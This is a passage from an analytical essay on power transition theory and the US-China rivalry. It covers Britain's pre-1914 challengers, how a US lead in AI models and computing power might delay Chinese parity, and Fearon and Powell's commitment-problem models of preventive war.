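Definitions alone can reverse the finding on whether power transitions usually lead to war. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in a study for the US National Defense University, surveyed recent work on great power transitions since 1500 and concluded that the vast majority involved a direct war between great powers. Lebow and Valentino, covering much the same centuries, found that most transitions were peaceful. The claim that China and the United States have a 75 percent chance of war therefore deserves very little weight.

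Allison did not think war was certain, and he wrote the book partly to help prevent one. Chan worries that the book could make war more likely, because leaders who believe power transitions are dangerous may treat a rising state as an enemy and so make it one.

### Britain's two challengers

The case of Britain before 1914 best shows what dissatisfaction adds to the theory, because two countries were catching up with Britain at about the same time. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

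| Total output as a share of Britain's | 1870 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 72% | 88% | 106% |
| United States | 98% | 169% | 230% |

Britain fought Germany in 1914 but became steadily friendlier with the United States, which had reached parity with Britain earlier than Germany had and gone much further past it. Judging by parity alone, the United States should have worried Britain at least as much as Germany did.

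Supporters of the theory say that the United States was satisfied and Germany was not. Tammen and colleagues attribute American satisfaction to political institutions similar to Britain's, profitable British investment in the United States, and American distance from European politics. Germany had come late to the competition for colonies, and its foreign minister demanded a "place in the sun" in 1897. The next year, Germany began building a fleet that could threaten Britain in the North Sea.

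Chan treats the peaceful Anglo-American transition as evidence against the theory. Levy disagrees, because the theory predicts war only if the challenger is dissatisfied. He thinks it plausible that the United States accepted the existing liberal order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits.

But the United States may not have been satisfied. From the 1860s on, it kept high tariffs while Britain practiced free trade. In 1861 its navy took two Confederate envoys off a British mail ship, and Britain prepared for war. In 1895 Washington demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and President Cleveland hinted that he would use force. If these quarrels had led to war, historians would probably now describe the United States as a dissatisfied challenger. Scholars risk circular reasoning if they infer that a state was satisfied because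 it did not fight, and then use its satisfaction to explain the peace.

British concessions may explain much of the United States' satisfaction. Britain agreed to arbitration over Venezuela, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. It could give way in the Americas without great harm to its interests, and by then it was more worried about Germany. On this account, a leader can partly secure a rising power's satisfaction through concessions, though some require giving up much more than others. Chan recommends that Washington accommodate China by reducing its support for Taiwan, but Taiwan has 23 million people who govern themselves, so that concession would be very different from giving up a share in an unbuilt canal.

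Geography is another explanation. Holmes (2014) points out that Britain faced three rising powers at the turn of the twentieth century (Germany, Japan and the United States) and fought only Germany, the one nearby. Japan is a weak test of power transition theory because its economy was only about a third the size of Britain's, but distance clearly made American growth less threatening to Britain.

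Rauch (2017), in *A tale of two power transitions*, suggests that satisfaction isn't the right variable for the American case. He adds a third condition, the "will to power," meaning a state's commitment to using its strength to shape the international order. The United States had the strength but showed little interest in leading, so he describes its rise as a missed or avoided transition. On his view, nobody found out how it would behave as a leader until decades later.

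The German case is also a problem for the theory. By 1912 the naval race was mostly over and relations between London and Berlin had improved. Germany's leaders were more afraid of Russia's growth than eager to take Britain's place, and Britain entered the war largely to stop Germany from dominating Europe. Levy therefore thinks that Allison and the power transition theorists are both wrong to treat 1914 as mainly an Anglo-German contest. Dissatisfaction does help to distinguish Germany from the United States, but the war did not begin as the fight between a rising challenger and the leading power that the theory describes.

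### What AI could change

Power transition researchers disagree about whether China has already reached parity. At market exchange rates, China's output is about two-thirds of America's, which is below the threshold for parity. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it is larger than America's. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a different index, used in many studies of war, that combines military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. China passed the United States on that index around the turn of the century. The index doesn't measure AI directly, though data centers would increase a country's energy consumption.

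The theory may still be a good way to think about AI. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (posted August 2026) argues that most scholars treat AI as a separate capability, such as a weapon or an industry. Power transition theory already traces power to demographic, economic and political sources, and AI could affect all of them. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how large the effects would be.

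China has about four times as many people as the United States, which is the main reason to expect it to overtake the United States. If AI systems come to do much of the work that people now do, national power will depend less on the number of workers and more on computing power. The United States is well ahead in computing power, so AI could take away China's largest long-term advantage.

Political capacity might favor China instead. A government can use AI to find and tax hidden income, or to direct money to the industries it wants to expand. It can also use AI to watch its citizens, as Anthropic fears Beijing will. An authoritarian state with few legal limits might do these things more thoroughly than a democracy. But AI could also put many people out of work and weaken whichever government handles that badly.

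If AI increased American power faster than Chinese power, parity would come later or not at all, and the theory would predict a longer peace. Unlike Anthropic's claim about deterrence, this argument doesn't require a decisive weapon or a belief in Beijing that the US has secret capabilities. It does require the AI lead to produce a large difference in national power, so being 12 or 24 months ahead in models would matter only to the extent that it produced that difference.

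China's discontent also depends on how the United States gets ahead. If the United States stays ahead because American companies use AI well and the economy grows quickly, while China also grows richer, Sample's findings suggest that China's growing wealth would make it more satisfied. If the United States gets the same lead by denying China chips and slowing its growth, China loses some of the wealth that might have reconciled it to the existing order, and it has a new grievance. Rauch warns more generally that containing a state that is not yet dissatisfied may make it so.

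Whether this discontent is dangerous depends on how strictly one reads the theory. If war requires both parity and dissatisfaction, a dissatisfied China that is far behind won't start a major war, and the US lead keeps the peace while it lasts, but it may not last. If, for example, restrictions delayed parity from 2035 to 2045 but raised the chance that China would be deeply dissatisfied when it arrived from 20 percent to 60 percent, the United States would gain ten safer years and then face a much worse transition. Those years could still be worth having if the two governments used them to settle their disputes. If discontent is dangerous even without parity, the restrictions also add some risk from the start.

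AI could also interfere with the gradual bargaining that Kim and Morrow described. Governments can watch a rival's economy or navy grow and adjust over many years. Adjusting to a model that a company has built but not released is harder, because other governments may not know it exists.

### Whether China is dissatisfied

At their summit in Beijing on May 14, 2026, Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump whether China and the United States could "overcome the Thucydides Trap" and establish a new model for relations between great powers. The Washington Examiner's *China's Xi Jinping warns of world being at 'crossroads'* (2026) reports that he also called for the two countries to be partners rather than rivals.

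Xi had used the phrase before, and it suits him because anyone who accepts the comparison also accepts that China is a rising power close to matching the United States, and that Washington shares the responsibility for avoiding a war. Trump noticed the implication. *US presidency* (Mulrenan, 2026) reports that he wrote on social media afterward that Xi had "very elegantly" referred to the United States as perhaps a declining nation. Trump agreed that this had been true two years earlier, but said the country was now the "hottest" in the world.

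Xi's question is therefore weak evidence about whether the theory is right, and it isn't clear evidence of discontent either. A satisfied leader might ask it out of a sincere wish for peace, and a dissatisfied one might ask it to win concessions. Xi was more direct about Taiwan, which he called the most important issue between the two countries and one that could bring them into conflict. This fits Sample's finding that territorial disputes are a strong source of dissatisfaction.

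On most other issues, China's position is harder to classify. Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit*, argues that China is mostly working within institutions that the United States built, while the United States withdraws from them or tries new rules. China still wants Washington to supply some public goods, such as keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, and doesn't seem eager to pay for the whole system itself. On this view, the two countries' roles in the theory are wrong. Organski assumed that the dominant state is always satisfied because it wrote the rules, but that state may come to dislike rules that help its rival grow.

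*Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* goes further, arguing that the United States began the current strategic competition to stop and reverse China's rise. Other scholars view China's behavior less favorably. In the 2020 roundtable, Tadeusz Kugler pointed to its nuclear expansion, its growing navy, its seizure of disputed areas in the South China Sea and its troops on a contested border with India.

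A state that expects to be stronger later has a reason to hide its dissatisfaction. Duan, in *Power transition in process*, notes that a rising power may accommodate the dominant power to avoid early hostility, which makes it hard for the dominant power to recognize a challenger in time. China's support for existing institutions could mean that it is satisfied with them or that it is waiting until it is stronger. Levy adds that even a dissatisfied state may pursue its aims by means that carry little risk of war.

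### The case for a peaceful transition

In *Understanding change in times of crises* (2026), He, Wivel and colleagues, including the political scientist T. V. Paul, think that American relative decline is probably unavoidable but need not lead to a major war. They consider a world war between the United States and China unlikely, though they don't rule out serious crises or even a war over Taiwan.

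The most important reason is nuclear deterrence, which neither Imperial Germany nor its rivals faced. He and colleagues also think that current military technology favors defense, whereas European leaders before 1914 believed that a quick attack would win. Finally, governments now have other ways to compete, including trade measures and influence within international institutions, and smaller states are freer to refuse to take sides.

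Some writers point to the end of the Cold War as a recent transition that happened without a great power war. It shows that a great power can lose its position without fighting, but Organski described a challenger overtaking the leader. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States when it collapsed, and no other challenger was overtaking the United States.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals, partly to see whether they would act as power transition theory predicts for rising and declining powers. Even if their behavior closely matched the theory, it would not be evidence about how states behave, because the models were trained on text that includes the theory and had no real country at stake.

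He and colleagues expect AI to spread power to companies, other organizations and many governments, so that no single state controls it. The one exception they allow is a breakthrough that gives one great power or coalition a foolproof means of attack that nobody else has. They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. American export controls are an attempt to slow that spread.

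## How a lead in AI becomes national power, or fails to

Power transition theory measures power mainly by economic output, and by that measure a six-month lead in AI models does not by itself make a country more powerful. Better models add to its power only if its companies, government and armed forces get more out of them than a rival's get out of slightly older ones. That can happen within days, for example when an intelligence agency uses a new model to break into a foreign network, but earlier technologies took decades to produce gains across a whole economy.

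### The lead in months, chips and users

Most estimates of the US lead in AI models compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight (downloadable) models, which are Chinese, so they also roughly compare the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the closed model had changed. The count grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it depends partly on the date of measurement.

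The research group Epoch AI made similar comparisons with other tests, and so did *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Ability tested | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
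| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Following furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The size of the measured lead depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Both problems could make the American lead look smaller than it is, although Chinese labs have unreleased models too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese labs lose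 access to foreign chips and to the outputs of American models.

The American advantage in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also far more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4 percent, even though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if the company had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone.

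But Chinese developers can use more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. Huawei had only 28 percent of China's market for AI chips in the first half of 2026, behind Nvidia's 34 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei will make all year. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The same page reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

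World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If China's capacity grew at that rate, it would take about 1.7 years (ln(7.2)/ln(3.3)) to grow 7.2-fold and reach today's American level. On that assumption, the United States is about 20 months ahead in computing power. Its lead in test scores is only three to ten months.

Distillation explains part of the difference, since it lets a lab skip some of the expensive research. The difference also arises because a country needs only one successful model to match a test score, but needs enough chips to serve every person and company that uses the model. A chip shortage may therefore limit China's use of AI more than its best scores suggest.

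Figures on use are less reliable. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16 percent in China. But China's official internet information center had already counted 515 million Chinese users in June 2025, more than a third of the population. These figures leave it unclear which country was ahead, and neither source measures how much work people did with the technology. Revenue is a better guide to what customers find valuable, and the American lead in revenue is large. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, revenue leaves out the benefits of models that people run for free.

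### Monopoly profits or widespread use

Which of these measures matters most depends on how technology makes countries powerful. George Modelski and William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), argued that world leadership comes from dominating new industries. A country that pioneers an industry can charge high prices until others copy it, and can spend the profits on its navy and the next industry. They traced this pattern from the Portuguese spice trade through British cotton and railways to American cars and electronics. In their account, each leader dominated one wave of new industries before a major war and another after it, so the precedent gives little reason to expect an AI lead to keep the peace.

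If AI is a leading industry in this sense, being first matters a great deal, and American companies should be earning monopoly profits. They do take in most of the revenue. But according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September 2026 was three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. Competition that close limits what American companies can charge. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest as more about economics than ability.

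In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a different explanation of how technology makes countries powerful. He argues that what matters most is how widely a country uses a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry, and brings its full benefits only after people change how they work. With electricity, for example, factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

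On this view, a new technology most benefits the country that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to farms, shops and factories, even if another country invented it. Ding tested the idea on three periods.

Ding attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution more to the spread of iron machinery across many trades than to cotton or steam. He thinks cotton was too narrow an industry, and steam spread too late, to explain it. Although France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines.

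In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated chemicals, the most advanced new industry, and made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economy. American firms were better at using machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American universities were behind Germany's in chemistry, but they trained many mechanical engineers in a standard way.

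Japan's challenge in electronics is the hardest case for Modelski and Thompson to explain. By the late 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and had about half of the world semiconductor market. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power, but it did not. American companies used computers in a wider range of industries, including retail and finance, and American universities had expanded computer science earlier.

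The collapse of Japan's property and stock markets after 1989 also held it back, as did its smaller population. With half as many people as the United States, Japan would have needed twice the output per person to match the size of the American economy. Three cases can't establish a general law, especially when scholars choose each period's important technology in hindsight. Still, Japan and Germany both show that a country can dominate the most advanced industry of its time without becoming the leading power.

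Ding's argument suggests that a few months' lead in models matters much less than the number of people who can put AI to work. He expects AI to take decades to reshape economies, and he has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, the United States has an advantage that comes more from its universities and businesses than from having the best model.

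AI could also be an exception to Ding's theory. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI agents can already write software and may come to do much of the engineering work that Ding thinks limits adoption. And if AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic expects, the leader's models could pull far ahead before anyone has finished adopting the previous ones. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that countries counting on adopting AI well might then never catch up. Ding's theory is also about economic power, which builds slowly, so it applies less well to a lead that lasts a year and matters mainly in cyberwarfare.

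### How long until parity

If *r* is the challenger's output as a share of the leader's, and output stands in for power, the number of years until the challenger reaches the 80 percent threshold for parity is

*t* = ln(0.8 / *r*) / (challenger's growth rate − leader's growth rate).

The formula uses a logarithm because growth compounds. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast that China's output in 2026 would be about 65 percent of America's at market exchange rates. The table starts from that figure and shows how much the answer depends on growth.

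| China's growth | US growth | Years until China reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2.0% | 8 |
| 4.2% | 2.1% | 10 |
| 4.5% | 3.5% | 21 |
| 4.5% | 4.3% | 104 |

The 10-year figure uses the IMF's growth forecasts for 2026. The 21-year figure assumes that AI raises American growth by 1.5 percentage points and doesn't change China's. The last row uses the annualized US growth rate for the third quarter of 2026, which Axios reported in November. One quarter is a weak basis for extrapolation, especially one in which companies were spending heavily on data centers, but the result shows how sensitive the formula is when the two growth rates are close. If they were equal, the two economies would never reach parity.

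The formula also assumes that exchange rates and relative prices stay constant. In 2021 China's output was about three-quarters of America's, and the formula would have predicted parity within a few years. China's economy has since grown faster than America's in real terms, but the ratio fell because the yuan weakened against the dollar and prices rose much faster in the United States.

Purchasing-power figures avoid that problem by valuing goods at the same prices in both countries. On the IMF's figures, China's economy passed 80 percent of the size of America's around 2010 and is about 37 percent larger in 2026. By this measure, an AI boom could no longer delay parity. To push China back below 80 percent, the United States would have to grow two percentage points a year faster than China for about 27 years.

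Purchasing-power figures account for lower prices in China, where a dollar's worth of yuan pays for more soldiers, construction workers and electricity than a dollar does in the United States. Market exchange rates are better for things that a country has to buy abroad, such as advanced chips, but relying on them alone can mislead. In 1995, when the yen was very strong, Japan's output was more than 70 percent of America's at market rates but only about 40 percent at purchasing-power parity.

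### What AI would have to add

American productivity growth doesn't yet show a boost of 1.5 points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour outside farming had grown 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. That is faster than the average of 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, so AI may be contributing something, but no faster than the average since 1947. Ding would expect this, since the gains from a general-purpose technology come late.

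Forecasts of the eventual effect differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. If the United States received all of that gain and China none, it would delay parity by about three months. At the other extreme, Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined in 2021 whether AI could cause "explosive" growth of 30 percent a year. In models of this kind, AI systems and robots do the work of people, and part of their output goes into building more of them, which raises output further. Growth stays much lower if some essential tasks still need people, or if energy and materials run short.

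How much a lead in models is worth depends on the size of AI's effect on growth. Suppose AI adds 1.5 percentage points to growth wherever companies use it, and China gets the same boost two years after the United States. If China starts at 4.5 percent growth and the United States at 2 percent, the gap in growth rates shrinks to one point for those two years and then returns to 2.5. China reaches parity after about 9.5 years instead of 8.3, so the two-year lead delays parity by 14 months. For parity to take the full 21 years, the United States would have to keep the entire benefit to itself for two decades.

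Now suppose the United States starts growing at 30 percent a year, and China does the same two years later. In the meantime China's output falls from 65 percent of America's to 42 percent, and it stays there if the two economies then grow at the same rate. A 24-month lead, the most Anthropic hopes for, would therefore change the balance of power a great deal if growth were explosive, but very little if AI turned out to be like earlier technologies.

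### Copying and slow adoption

In both examples, the two years refer to when each economy begins to benefit, which may not match the lag in models. Copying is one way to shorten that lag. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved to block chip smuggling, chip rental abroad and distillation all at once. If the lag grows to nine months, that would be good evidence that copying had kept it short. If it doesn't, Chinese labs were probably relying more on their own research than Anthropic believes.

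Experts disagree about whether anyone can keep such a technology to themselves. In July 2026, CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported a survey of more than 350 specialists in foreign policy and related fields on how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected the ability to stay concentrated in two or three actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few took a middle position, with only 10 percent of answers falling between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

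An average would hide this split, and a policy based on it would suit hardly anyone's forecast. More than 65 percent thought a major open release would spread the technology, and 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it. Respondents who expected concentration weren't necessarily predicting an American lead, because one of the two or three actors could be China. Also, the survey asked about building AI, whereas Ding's theory is about using it. Dozens of countries could have excellent models in 2035 and still differ widely in what they gained from them.

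A leader can also waste its advantage by adopting AI slowly. If American hospitals, factories and government agencies take a year longer than Chinese ones to start using a new model, a 12-month lead in models gives them no head start. As a military example, Segal describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the company's Claude model could be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran.

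China has tried to avoid such disputes through what it calls military-civil fusion, a policy meant to move technologies like AI quickly from companies to the armed forces. Its government has also promoted AI across the economy since 2017. A government can order ministries and state-owned companies to adopt AI, but they may still use it badly, and they will need chips to run it.

### The cost of staying ahead

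A lead in AI can also become too expensive to maintain. In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt describe the United States and China as AI empires, on which other countries depend for models, chips and computing services. Klaassen is a doctoral candidate at Oxford, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They argue that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a rival, so the outcome may depend on who can afford the AI race rather than on who builds the most powerful AI first.

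One of the essay's examples is the battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906. Its heavy guns made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Germany could now compete with little need to match Britain's older fleet. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while a new government was also introducing old-age pensions. The essay overstates the damage in describing Britain's advantage as wiped out, because Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914. But staying ahead had become much more expensive. The United States could face a similar problem if a new method let developers train excellent models with far fewer chips, because the country would lose the most from a fall in the value of computing power.

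The three authors derive a trilemma from such cases, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's translation (2026). A great power can manage two of the following, but rarely all three for long: leading in technology, keeping up its military commitments around the world, and paying for generous welfare at home. The US government already spends more on interest than on defense, about $881 billion compared with $874 billion in 2024.

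The economist Andrew Watt objects that the essay confuses money with real resources. A government that borrows in its own currency can always make the payments, so its debt is manageable rather than crushing. Britain after 1945 was different because it owed large sums in dollars, which it could not print. In Watt's view, the limit is real resources. An engineer who builds data centers can't build submarines at the same time, however the government pays for them.

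Neither the United States nor China has a clear advantage in real resources. Ferguson and his coauthors point out that the United States has the best chips but an aging power grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks advanced chips. So far, the chip shortage seems to hurt more. Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

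The comparison with battleships is also weak because taxpayers paid for the Royal Navy, while investors have paid for most American AI. Segal reports that private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3 billion for nonmilitary AI research in 2025. As long as investors keep paying, the race takes little money away from American pensions or aircraft carriers. If investors lost confidence, Washington would have to pay for the lead itself or let it shrink, and would then face the trilemma.

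## Fast shifts in power and the motive for preventive war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on each side's chance of winning should be able to divide the stakes roughly in proportion to those chances, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that governments bluff and keep military secrets, so each can misjudge the other. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side misjudges anything.

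Suppose China has a 40 percent chance of winning a war over some dispute today, and everyone expects American advances in AI to cut that to 20 percent within two years. Both countries would gain from a deal that gave China 40 percent of the stakes permanently and avoided the war. But in two years the United States could demand new terms, and no court could stop it. American leaders might intend to keep the deal, but China can't be sure that they or their successors will, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

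Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can lead to preventive wars, first strikes, and fights over territory, such as the Golan Heights, that makes its owner stronger in the next dispute. Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

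### When fighting now pays

In a simplified version of Powell's model, two states divide a prize, such as influence over a region, in every period. The declining state's chance of winning a war is *q*₁ now and *q*₂ from the next period on. A war permanently decides who gets the prize but destroys a share *d* of its value. The declining state weights the future by *b* and the present by 1 − *b*.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect *q*₁(1 − *d*). If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it today is the whole prize, which is worth 1 − *b*. From the next period on, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is *q*₂(1 − *d*). So the declining state gains by fighting now if

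*q*₁(1 − *d*) > (1 − *b*) + *b* · *q*₂(1 − *d*).

If *b* is 0.9, *d* is 0.2 and *q*₁ is 0.4, fighting now is worth 0.32 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.72*q*₂. Fighting is therefore better if *q*₂ is below about 0.31. For example, if the state's chance will fall to 0.2, its future is worth only 0.144. Getting the whole prize today would raise the total to 0.244, which is still less than 0.32.

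If the decline is slower and the chance falls only from 0.4 to 0.38, the future is worth 0.274, and the rising state can make up the difference by giving away 46 percent of the prize today. It can make similar offers in later periods, so the declining state could slip from 0.4 to 0.2 in ten small steps without a war, although it would have fought over the same fall in one step.

The table keeps *b* at 0.9 and shows how far the declining state's chance of winning must fall before war pays.

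| Share of the prize that war destroys | If its chance is 40% now | If its chance is 70% now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 31% | Below 64% |
| 50% | Below 22% | Below 56% |
| 80% | War never pays | Below 22% |
| 90% | War never pays | War never pays |

A smaller shift in power is enough to make the stronger state in the right-hand column fight. When war destroys 20 percent of the prize, it will fight over a fall of just over six percentage points, compared with just over nine for the weaker state. The stronger state already expects most of the prize, so its rival has little left to offer as compensation.

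If *q*₂ equals *q*₁, the condition reduces to *q*₁(1 − *d*) > 1, which is impossible. A constant lead therefore gives the weaker side no motive for preventive war, however large the lead is.

When the shift is fast enough, only the cost of fighting can prevent war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) makes this point about a closely related model, in which war is avoidable only if it would cost the declining state enough. The cost required depends partly on how patient that state is. If *b* is 0.95 instead of 0.9, a state with a 40 percent chance of winning would fight even a war that destroyed 80 percent of the prize, provided it expected its chance to fall below 16 percent.

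Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power, which is to escape the cost of deterrence. Suppose two equal states each get 50 from a prize of 100 and spend 15 on deterring the other, which leaves each with 35. A war would destroy 20 and give each state an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth an average of 40 to each if the winner no longer has to arm. An AI race that grew expensive enough could give both governments this motive, even if neither expected to fall behind.

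### A growing American lead and a closing one

In the first application of the formula, China is the declining state. Suppose the US lead grows from 6 months to 24 by 2028, as Anthropic hopes, and Chinese leaders expect this to reduce their chance of winning a war over Taiwan from 40 percent to 20. They would gain by attacking before 2028 if they thought the war would stay conventional and destroy a fifth of what they were fighting for, but not if they thought it might well become nuclear, so that the expected loss was 80 percent.

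The formula assumes that the decline is permanent, but China might expect to catch up again. If it got the whole prize today and nothing in the next period, then recovered its 40 percent chance for good, waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.32, or about 0.36. It could expect only 0.32 from fighting. At these values, even a complete but temporary loss of influence doesn't justify a war, unless Washington could use that period to settle the dispute permanently.

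How Americans describe their aims therefore matters. A 24-month lead that China expects to close threatens it much less than the self-reinforcing lead that Anthropic describes, even if both are the same size in 2028. Talk of "locking in" an advantage may reassure American readers, but it also gives Beijing reason to think that waiting won't help.

In the second application, the US is the declining state. If its chance of winning a war is 70 percent now and will be 50 percent once China catches up, a war now would be worth fighting if it destroyed half the prize, but not if it destroyed 80 percent. The leading state can therefore have a stronger motive for war than the state behind it, and the danger from a US lead doesn't end when the lead stops growing.

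All these probabilities are invented, and no government could estimate its own so precisely. The model also treats war as all or nothing, whereas an attack on data centers might only slow a rival down. In models like this one, the rising state has no reason to start a war, because time favors it. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that this prediction fits badly with the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan attacked although both were weak and rising.

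### Shifts that leaders cannot see

Powell's model takes the coming shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro point out that governments often choose to bring such shifts about, for example by building a bomb. If a rival would notice the project and attack, the government does better not to start it. If the rival would notice but not think the bomb worth a war, the government can build it in peace. War can therefore occur only when the rival would fight to prevent a bomb but can't tell whether the government is building one.

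Suppose a government rates the harm of a preventive war at 30 and the benefit of stopping a real weapons program at 50. It expects to gain from attacking if it thinks the program is more than 60 percent likely to exist. It will sometimes attack when there is no program. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely to stop weapons programs that Iraq had ended years earlier.

Governments may find AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A satellite can photograph a large data center but can't show what the models inside can do. A government could therefore go to war because it wrongly believes a rival has made a breakthrough, or fail to notice a real one.

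Secrecy can also mislead both sides about who would win. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight.

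In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect AI to make such disagreements more common. Officials can count missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. A secret cyberattack might also leave a country weaker than its government realizes.

It is hard to test whether expected shifts in power cause wars, because researchers can usually measure only the shifts that happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) instead estimates the shifts that leaders could have anticipated, and finds that war was more likely when those shifts were larger. This supports the theory across many pairs of states, but wars are so rare that even a large increase in the risk can leave war unlikely.

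### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Germany in 1914 is the standard example of a great power that feared a fast shift in power. Russia was starting a program to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recorded that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then.

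All the elements of the commitment problem were present. The shift in power was large, it had an approximate date, and Russia couldn't convincingly promise not to use its new army against Germany.

But the evidence from July 1914 is mixed. Fearon uses the crisis as an example of bluffing. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly he was backing Austria, so Britain may not have realized until late in the crisis that it needed to warn Germany more firmly.

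German leaders seem to have hoped to win the dispute without a general war, but accepted a high risk of one because they thought Germany would be worse off fighting in 1917. On this reading, the fear of decline made a reckless policy look reasonable but didn't make war certain. If German leaders had wanted a war with Russia whatever happened, it would hardly have mattered to them whether Russia was bluffing.

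### Attacks on nuclear programs

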